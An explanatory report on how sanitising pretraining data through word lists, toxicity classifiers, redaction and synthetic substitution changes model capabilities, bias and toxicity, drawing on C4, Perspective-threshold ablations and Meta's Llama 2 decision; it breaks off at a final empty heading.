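# What language and image models lose when their training data is sanitised

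## How training data is sanitised and how the effects are measured

Data sanitisation is the removal, masking or replacement of material in an AI model's training data to make the data safer, cleaner or more private. Developers of language models remove abusive pages, pornography, phone numbers and sometimes technical detail about weapons from text gathered from the web. Developers of image models filter pictures in much the same way. Sanitisation is routine, but its effects are hard to measure because a developer who trains only on the sanitised data has no model trained on the original data for comparison.

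A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model's average prediction error on a text is called its loss, and lower is better. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning as building on general knowledge from pretraining. So what developers remove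 from the pretraining data tends to have the most effect on what a model knows, though the model can still get a missing fact from post-training or from a user's prompt.

### Filtering, redaction and synthetic substitution

Filtering uses a rule or a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) to remove whole documents or single tokens. For example, a developer might delete every web page that contains a word from a list of slurs. Most filtering does not target harmful content. Wang and colleagues give the usual order as quality filtering, then the removal of duplicates, then toxicity filtering. The early steps can remove most of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the public dataset DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1% of its raw text.

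Redaction keeps the document and masks parts of it. "Anna Weber lives in Kassel" becomes "PERSON1 lives in Kassel".

Synthetic substitution replaces human-written text with text that a model has generated or rewritten. For example, a developer might have a model turn an abusive forum thread into a calm lesson about why the insults hurt. Developers also mix generated text into pretraining data because they are running short of good human text, a reason unrelated to safety.

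### Five ways a model can change

Developers filter training data to make a model worse at a targeted subject, called the forget domain, while leaving everything else, called the retain domain, intact. The intended loss is rarely complete. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, points out that the model can still learn as usual from every document a classifier misses.

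Harmless content goes out along with the harmful, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose 1% of documents are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 documents:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Kept | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About two thirds of what the classifier removes (198 of 293) is harmless, although its error rates look respectable. Harmful documents are so rare that the 2% of harmless documents it wrongly removes outnumber the 95% of harmful ones it catches. If 10% of the documents were harmful, about 16% of what the same classifier removed would be harmless, and if only one in a thousand were harmful, the figure would be over 95%. Losing 2% of the good text to remove nearly all of the bad would be reasonable if the mistakes fell at random,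 but they mostly fall on text that resembles the classifier's target, such as a nurse's account of an overdose or a court report that quotes a threat.

Developers can choose whether a filter is more likely to miss target text or to flag harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which removed discussion of AI systems from its corpus, prioritised recall (the share of the target that a filter catches) over precision (the share of flagged text that is the target), and its blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targeted hazardous biology, sent a document to a trained classifier only if it contained more than two terms from a blocklist, so 91.58% of pretraining documents never reached the classifier. In the worked example, a second check that cleared nine in ten of the wrongly flagged documents and still flagged all 95 harmful ones would cut the harmless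 share of the discarded documents from two thirds to about 17%.

A filter that judges whole documents discards good passages on otherwise noisy pages, and *FLUX* (2026) criticises earlier data pipelines for this. Token filtering can remove the offending span and keep the rest. A filter can also misjudge an entire kind of writing. When Reflection AI applied a standard set of web-quality rules to the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam, the rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each group, although they were not written to remove equations. That came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in the training mixture.

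Filtering also gives the remaining pages a larger share of the data. If a filter deletes half of the forum pages from a corpus of 60 news pages, 30 forum pages and 10 medical pages, news rises from 60% to 71% of the corpus with no news pages added. Such shifts most affect the long tail, the many facts, people and situations that each appear only a few times. If a filter drops 30% of the pages on a small subject, treating each page independently, a fact that appears on only two pages has a 9% chance of disappearing (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), while a fact repeated on thousands of pages is very likely to remain. In an experiment in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

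Redaction instead leaves the sentence in place but breaks the link between a name and its facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names throughout a pretraining corpus with numbered placeholders, so "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in". A name keeps the same placeholder within one document but gets an unrelated one in the next. The model can therefore still learn how biographies are written and keep track of Person74 within a document, but it has no fixed name under which to collect facts across documents. Some links survive, because the software that finds names missed an estimated 10–13% of mentions, and a phrase like "the 44th President" identifies Obama without naming him. The method also splits some people in two, since "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually received different placeholders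 within the same document.

Finally, a model that rewrites a million forum posts adds its own stock phrases, cautious tone, errors and choice of topics to them. Unlike filtering, synthetic substitution adds text as well as removing it, so a change in the trained model may come from the absence of the old text or the presence of the new. An experiment that only compares models trained on the original and substituted data cannot separate these two effects.

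### Capability, disposition and calibration

A capability is what a model can do when somebody asks it or trains it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on an occasion). A sanitised model that fails a test may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but not produce it for that particular question. To investigate which, researchers often train the model a little further on the task and see how fast the ability comes back. The basic test of factual knowledge is the closed-book question, which the model must answer without supporting text.

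A disposition is what a model tends to do when several responses are open to it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls this a propensity and gives risk aversion as an example. A model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15. If a model can calculate this and still takes the $10, its choice reflects its disposition rather than its arithmetic. Dispositions also need to be scored differently from capabilities, because more capability seldom hurts, but a model can be too cautious or too reckless. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on the trait.

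Disposition and capability need separate tests. For example, how often a model produces insults is largely a matter of disposition, but toxicity identification, the ability to recognise abusive or hateful text, is a capability. A model trained on data without insults might rarely produce them but also be poor at recognising abusive text.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Among the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The confidence may be a number that the model states in words or one that researchers compute from its output probabilities; Cohen and colleagues took the probability of the first token of the answer. The commonest summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin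 by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the fraction of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 12 (30%) are correct. Then

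$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.3 - 0.5| = 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14.$$

The ECE depends on how many bins the researcher picks, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) warns, and its absolute value does not show whether the model was overconfident (as here) or underconfident. A more serious weakness, described in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by attaching its average accuracy to every answer. If the model above, which is right 60 times in 100, reported 60% confidence every time, its ECE would be exactly zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

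The Brier score guards against this. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The original model scores 0.202 and the model that always reports 60% scores 0.24, so the measure correctly ranks the original model as better. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that the Brier score penalises poor discrimination between right and wrong answers as well as miscalibration. For sanitised models, it makes sense to read both measures alongside accuracy, because a model that answers few questions correctly and always reports low confidence is well calibrated.

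### What a fair test needs

Most of the evidence on sanitisation comes from ablations, experiments that remove one kind of data from training and measure what changes. They need matched models, which are trained identically except for the data change under study. Cohen and colleagues trained such pairs, one model on the original text and one on the masked text, with the same architecture, amount of data, tokenizer settings and optimisation settings. Comparing two published models from different companies wouldn't isolate the effect of the data, because the models differ in many other ways. Even matched models differ a little by chance, since training starts from random numbers. Reflection AI measured how much more computing the old training recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss, and treated a change as more than noise only if it exceeded 5%.

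Both models must also be trained on the same number of tokens. If a filter removes a tenth of the corpus and the filtered model trains only on what is left, its training is shorter, and that alone may explain a drop in general ability.

To keep the counts equal, the experimenter has to replace the removed text and state what replaced it. *Alignment Pretraining* drew the replacement at random from the documents that the filter had kept. This is a sensible default, though it means the filtered model is trained on some documents more often. Modest repetition probably does little harm, since Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which up to four passes over a dataset worked almost as well as fresh text. Repetition becomes a serious problem when a filter keeps only a few per cent of the pool. If the replacement were new web pages or generated text, the result would partly reflect the quality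 of that text.

The last requirement is to test more than one model size. Reflection AI tested changes to its data on a ladder of progressively larger models and found little signal in those with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters (the parameters that the model uses for any one token). The best amount of filtering also changed with model size. The company sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers. The smallest models in one series did best on the top three tiers and the largest on the top six, and for Beam itself the company kept nine. Someone who tested only the small models would have recommended a filter much too strict for Beam. Many experiments on sanitisation use models of one or two billion parameters or fewer, which is a reason for some caution about their results.

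### Masking a prompt and masking the training data

A much easier experiment that looks similar is to mask the names in the questions given to an existing model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for five models and eleven benchmarks. On RGB, where the model answers from documents supplied with the question, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, four of the five models improved, and the researchers suspect that names had been triggering false associations. In one failure, on a question about what causes a solar eclipse, the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location tags, and the model picked the option that, with the names put back, has the Earth's shadow falling on the Sun.

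The evidence suggests that models trained on masked text can work well from documents. Cohen and colleagues gave their models questions from the Natural Questions benchmark with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The model trained on masked text scored 44.9, against 35.7 for its matched counterpart, even though the questions and passages it received were also masked.

In the prompt experiment, the model's parameters don't change, so it keeps everything it learned about London. The mask cuts off access to that knowledge, using a notation the model has had little practice reading. In the training experiment, the model mostly never saw the facts, but it spent its whole pretraining learning to read placeholders. It got further practice when Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the benchmarks' own training examples, masked in the same way. The studies used different benchmarks and models,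 so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, but their opposite signs are enough to show that prompt masking is a poor guide to what redaction does in training.

### What developers do today

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English-language models and datasets and sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight groups. Some developers take text only from reputable sources (BERT, an early Google model, learned from Wikipedia and books) or start from pages that web users have recommended. Others score pages by how closely they resemble good writing, run toxicity classifiers, apply word lists and similar rules, or block whole web addresses. A few use human reviewers. The last group covers developers who cite their own safety policy, which can refer to very different practices. Meta's Llama 3 team, for example, labelled toxic text but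 did not remove it, and used the labels at a later step.

The reports have become less informative over time. A 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues led some developers, for a time, to publish their filters and data. Later reports tend to give filtering only a sentence or two. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and gives little further detail. The survey found no mention of harm filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. This lack of disclosure is weak evidence about what the companies did, since a company can filter heavily without reporting it.

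The survey covers reports only up to 2024, but Reflection AI's report on Beam, from late 2026, fits the pattern. It devotes many pages to filtering for quality, with token counts at every step, and one paragraph to filtering for safety. The company removed duplicates to limit memorisation, removed or redacted sensitive personal data, and filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. The paragraph gives no figure for how much text any of these steps removed.

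## Word lists and harm filters: whose text disappears

Companies now publish little about their harm filters, so the best evidence on whose text a filter removes comes from an older public dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced C4 as pretraining text for Google's T5 model. The paper included the filtering rules, so other researchers could rebuild the dataset without the harm filter and see what it had removed.

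### How one word removes a page

Raffel and colleagues started with the text of web pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had collected in April 2019. They kept only lines that ended in punctuation and had at least three words. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that language-detection software did not recognise as English, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means program code. One further rule, the harm filter, removed every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise ...".

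The list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to keep its search box from suggesting embarrassing words. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counts 403 words in a copy of it and quotes the company's test for including one: "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?" That test is sensible for autocomplete, because users can still type "sex" themselves. In C4, the entry for "sex" removed any page that used the word, whether it was pornography or advice on contraception.

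The rule also applies regardless of page length, so long pages are much more likely to be removed. If each 400-word passage has a 5% chance of containing a listed word, a 4,000-word page has a 40% chance of removal (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The real figures fit this pattern. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with every rule except the word list and got 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens. With the list, C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed.

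The filtering also affected T5's vocabulary. Its developers derived the model's English word pieces from the cleaned text, where the listed words no longer appeared, so T5 splits "sex" into two tokens, "s" and "ex".

Some developers still filter this way. *Fietje* (2024), a report on a Dutch language model, describes dropping every document that contained a listed word. The list included "zak", which can mean a bag or a pocket, and "pleuritis", the medical name for inflammation around the lungs. The report admits the list is strict and proposes using classifiers or other measures in later versions.

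### Whose pages the C4 list removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some others were hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care.

They then searched for mentions of 22 identity terms and calculated how strongly each went with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares the removal rate among pages that mention a term with the removal rate overall:

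$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{mention})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

A score of zero means that mentioning a term makes no difference to whether the list removes a page. If the list removed 8% of all pages but 32% of those mentioning a term, that term would score log 4. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, well above racial and ethnic terms. This is partly because pornography also uses words for sexual orientation. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

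The differences between dialects were larger. A statistical model built by other researchers from 60 million tweets and US census data assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. One cause is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without offence. Another may be that the dialect model, which was trained on tweets, partly picks out informal web pages, and these contain more swearing whoever wrote them.

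The word list explains only a little of the scarcity of these dialects in C4. African American English makes up 0.07% of pages in the finished dataset, and based on the removal rates, it would have made up about 0.11% without the list. Nearly all of the imbalance therefore comes from what Common Crawl had collected, the other cleaning rules or the way the dialect model classifies web pages. Still, losing 42% of a very small number of pages matters more than losing 42% of a large number, because each remaining page has to represent more of the dialect's variety.

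Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists and predicted that models trained on blocklist-filtered data would do badly on text by and about minorities. They didn't train any models to check.

### Seven filters on a newer crawl

While C4 is one dataset with one word list, Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same text, from Common Crawl's August 2024 collection. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, used software to find people's names, and matched the names to a database listing the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. The database was drawn mainly from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. Its "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

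Two of the filters were word lists: the Shutterstock list from C4 and a trimmed version of Hatebase, a collection of hate-speech terms. Three were toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective API; profanity-check, which the developers of the Pile dataset used to measure its profanity; and a fastText classifier, which helped to clean the Dolma dataset. The last two were quality filters, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The table gives the percentage of mentions of people that each filter removed.

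| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
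| *Mentions before filtering* | *85,276* | *15,272* | *22,185* | *5,292* |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women at a higher rate than men among both Western and post-colonial people, except that Perspective removed post-colonial women and men at the same rate. Origin had a less consistent effect. The Shutterstock list removed Western people at a higher rate than post-colonial people, and the Hatebase list did the reverse. The benchmark's conclusion that harm filters increase the underrepresentation of vulnerable groups is therefore much better supported for gender than for origin.

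The Shutterstock list lowers women's share of the mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2% (calculated from the table). The OpenWebText quality filter raises it to 24.7%, a change about ten times as large. But the table probably understates the Shutterstock list's effect in practice, because the benchmark applied the word lists sentence by sentence, while C4's developers removed whole pages.

The averages also hide which women are affected. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Among post-colonial women, modelling was among the top five occupations removed but not among the top five before filtering. For men, the occupations removed were much the same as those in the unfiltered text. Much of the gender gap seems to come from the removal of sexual content, in which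 women appear more often. Filters for sexual images have also lowered the share of women in image datasets. Whether this is a loss depends on how the model will be used. A developer may want fewer sentences about pornography, but removing them also leaves the model with less text about the women who work in it.

The filters differed widely in what they flagged as harmful. The most frequent matches from the Shutterstock list were sexual terms. Those from the Hatebase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so an ordinary sentence saying who someone is married to would count as hate speech. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, while profanity-check flagged 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check matched only 36% of the fastText classifier's decisions.

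The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged, so flagged sentences were about a quarter more common in what was left. A developer who relies on quality filtering to remove toxic text may instead increase its share of the data.

The benchmark covers only people well known enough to be in the database, which underrepresents women and non-Westerners. It also has no independent measure of harm, because a sentence counts as harmful when one of the filters flags it. It can therefore show how much each filter reduces representation, but not how much real harm the filter removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models and leave the effect on models to future work.

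### What filtering did to models in 2021

The experiments that measured this effect in trained models date from 2021. They used models that are tiny by current standards, and most developers have since shifted to reducing toxic output in post-training. The experiments still show how a biased filter can affect a model.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 medium, a pretrained OpenAI model, less toxic in four ways. One was to train it further on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. The other three left GPT-2's parameters unchanged and used a second model to steer or select its output. Only the first method changed the training data, so the study is mostly evidence about detoxification in general and only partly about sanitised data.

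They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is again better. One steering method, PPLM, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". For dialect, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in white-aligned and African American English. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African American versions. As the researchers strengthened another steering method, GeDi, the ratio climbed to almost 400. At that strength, GeDi damages the model so badly that nobody would use it, but the gap also widened at weaker settings.

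Crowdworkers saw the same pattern when they compared how the detoxified models and the original GPT-2 continued 100 half-finished tweets. They found the detoxified models less toxic, but usually less fluent and more likely to wander off topic. Quality was worse when the tweet was in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four detoxification methods rely on. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both as signs of toxicity.

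Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, come closer to a clean test of filtering. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch at DeepMind on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, all for the same number of steps. The filters removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, leaving 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. These thresholds are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher, so even under the mildest filter only about 4% of the removed documents scored that high. C4's word list had already removed pages from the comparison model's training data, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a second filter.

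With harmless prompts, the strictest filter cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 44% to 17%, and human raters also found less toxicity. The raters noticed hardly any difference in grammar or coherence. But accuracy fell on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. It went from 50.1% to 48.5%, 43.9% and 34.9% as the filters tightened. The strictest filter left the model less accurate than one under a third of its size trained on ordinary C4, which scored 41.9%.

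The loss rose on all text, but most on toxic text. Under the strictest filter, it rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones. The filter was meant to raise the loss on toxic text, but a classifier built on the model also became modestly worse at detecting toxicity.

Filtering unintentionally raised the model's loss more on text about some groups than on text about others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans suffered the largest rise of any ethnic group, although the original model did better on them (3.46) than on sentences about European Americans (3.68). These gaps were new, but the original model already did worse on tweets in African American English, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for white-aligned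 English, and filtering widened that gap.

Loss can also miss a bias entirely, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters on a model's output. Suppose that a filter accepts a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $c(x)$, which is never less than some small number $\epsilon$. The filtered model produces $x$ with probability $p(x)\,c(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. Since $Z$ is at most 1, this is at least $\epsilon\,p(x)$, and so

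$$\text{rise in loss per token} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

If a filter let through only one in a hundred million texts about female actors, the loss on a 500-token text would rise by at most 18.4/500, or about 0.04 per token. The model would almost never write about female actors, yet its loss would look nearly normal. A small gap in loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased, though a large gap is good evidence of bias. The researchers advise the same caution when the training data is filtered.

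### A word list against a likelihood filter

A filter that takes account of a page's meaning might do less damage than a word list. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried one at the AI company Cohere. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on their whole corpus, 366 gigabytes of web text. They then wrote four "trigger phrases" that expressed views they wanted to remove, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." They gave the model an excerpt from the beginning of each document, added a trigger phrase, and calculated the phrase's probability as a continuation. Such a phrase is more probable after a page of racist propaganda than after a recipe. They removed any document for which at least one phrase scored above a threshold, which made the dataset 3.7% smaller.

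The method picks out harmful text, but most of what it marks for removal is harmless. Eleven people at the company labelled a sample of documents and judged 9.4% of those marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of those marked to stay. Another 5.9% of the removals explained or argued against hateful views, and 83% were harmless. One removed page was a set of rules asking readers to keep their comments civil.

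The team next trained models with 355 million parameters on differently filtered data. Maximum toxicity is a score from Perspective for the models' output, and lower is better:

| Training data | LAMBADA accuracy | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 0.93 |
| Word list only | 62.19% | 0.88 |
| Likelihood filter, all four phrases | 67.54% | 0.78 |

On these numbers, the likelihood filter reduced toxicity more than the word list did and barely reduced accuracy. But the models trained on different amounts of distinct text, even though they all trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size and so processed equal amounts of text overall. The paper doesn't give the size of the corpus filtered only by the word list. It also states that the team always applied the likelihood filter after the word list. If so, the third model's data was a subset of the second's,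 and removing more documents recovered five points of accuracy. It is hard to see why removing a few per cent of mostly harmless pages would do that. Something may have gone wrong in the word-list run, or the order of filtering may have differed from the description.

The evidence that the word list does harm looks stronger. In a follow-up with models of 128 million parameters, filtering with the list cut LAMBADA accuracy from 48.97% to 46.15%. Ngo and colleagues wondered whether the tests were unfair to the filtered model because they contain listed words, but removing those items from LAMBADA barely changed either score. The filtered model was a little worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment is reasonably good evidence against word lists but only weak evidence for likelihood filtering.

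### Meta's decision to leave toxic text in

These results had influenced at least one major developer by 2023. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported that it had excluded some websites with a lot of personal information but had done "no additional filtering" of its pretraining data. It gave three reasons, citing both Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues: an unfiltered model is more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, heavy filtering can accidentally erase demographic groups, and a model that has seen toxic text needs fewer examples in later safety training. Meta said it had observed this last effect but gave no figures. It did not name its data sources, so it is unclear whether someone else had already filtered some of them.

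There was little toxic text to remove. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Meta still suspected that leaving it in had made the pretrained Llama 2 models more likely to produce toxic text, because they did no better than their rivals on toxicity tests. On ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces hateful text about various groups, the 70-billion-parameter model gave toxic output 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest model of the previous generation. Two sizes of a rival model, Falcon, scored 14.5% and 23.4%. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of filtering, since the models differed in many other ways. Meta warned developers not to deploy the pretrained models without further safety training.

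*Dolma* (2024), which documents a public training dataset, also interprets the Llama 2 report as describing a decision to deal with toxicity later in training. Dolma's own developers chose to filter, as did many others. The survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier lists toxicity classifiers for Qwen, Gemma and Yi-Lightning, and blocked web addresses for Falcon. Meta partly returned to filtering with Llama 3. The survey mentions only that Meta labelled toxic text, but Meta's own 2024 report on Llama 3 describes removing websites that the company rated as harmful or knew to contain adult content, and counting "dirty words" to find further adult sites. The worry about erasing groups had less influence than the wish for clean data. Dolma's developers did test how their toxicity classifier treated different English dialects, but the survey describes this as a notable exception.

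## Twenty-eight matched models and the question of compute

The experiments that Meta cited each tested only a few methods. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested many more filters under matched conditions. The team, mostly at Google Research, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the data's toxicity, quality, sources or age one at a time. They described this as the largest public set of such ablations.

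### Training and testing the models

They used two public datasets, C4 and the Pile. They rebuilt C4 without its word list. The Pile contains 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including books, research papers, computer code, court records and a web crawl. After removing near-duplicates, they trained every model for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so models with smaller datasets went through their data more often.

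The researchers filtered for toxicity by scoring each document with Perspective and dropping those above a threshold, which ranged from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. They filtered for quality with the classifier from Google's PaLM model, which scores how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also ran both filters in reverse, dropping the least toxic documents or the highest-quality ones.

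For question answering, the researchers fine-tuned each model on one set of questions, Natural Questions, and tested it on 27 sets covering subjects from medicine to fiction. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned it on collections of abusive and harmless text and measured how well it told the two apart. For toxic generation, they skipped fine-tuning, had the model continue both harmless and toxic prompts, and used Perspective to rate the toxicity of the output.

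### Producing toxic text and recognising it

The table shows the results for C4. The last three columns give the percentage change from the model trained on unfiltered C4. In the last column, a negative number means less toxic output.

| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
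| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| *Least toxic text* | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Low quality, lightest filter | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Low quality, second filter | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Low quality, third filter | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
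| Low quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| *Highest-quality text* | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |

The strictest toxicity filter roughly halved toxic generation, but question-answering scores fell by 2.7% and toxicity-identification scores by 5.2%. All three measures fell each time the researchers tightened the threshold, which is better evidence of the filter's effect than a comparison of just two models would be.

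Toxicity identification suffered most on the hardest material. On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless text designed to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On Toxigen, which contains subtler stereotypes about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The researchers had fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from the same collection before testing it, so some of what the model missed in pretraining was hard to restore later.

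A moderate filter offered a better trade-off. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic generation fell by 35% and toxicity identification by only 1.8%. A developer whose model will never moderate content might reasonably accept that loss. C4's word list reduced toxic generation about as much as a threshold of 0.7 did, but it removed 1.5 times as much text.

On the Pile, the strictest toxicity filter again removed about 40% of the data. Toxic generation fell by 31% and toxicity identification by 2.7%, so the trade-off occurs on both C4 and the Pile, though its size differs.

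Removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 had the opposite effect. It improved question answering by 1.7% and gave the best identification scores of any toxicity filter, but raised toxic generation by 15.6%. Longpre and colleagues recommend this reverse filter to developers who want a model that can recognise abuse. In their own results, though, the strictest quality filter looks like a better option, because it gave almost the same scores on all four identification tests (93.3, 91.4, 89.9 and 86.6, against 93.2, 91.4, 90.0 and 85.7) with less toxic output.

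One likely reason toxicity filtering makes a model worse at answering questions about unrelated subjects is that it removes a lot of good prose. In C4, documents that Perspective rated as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average and scored higher for quality than less toxic ones. In the Pile, books contained the most profanity and sexual content of any source, but were also among the best written. Toxic text itself may do little harm to general ability. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), a model scored 31.2% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, with no deliberately added toxic text and 32.8% when such text made up a fifth of the data.

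### What a quality classifier selects

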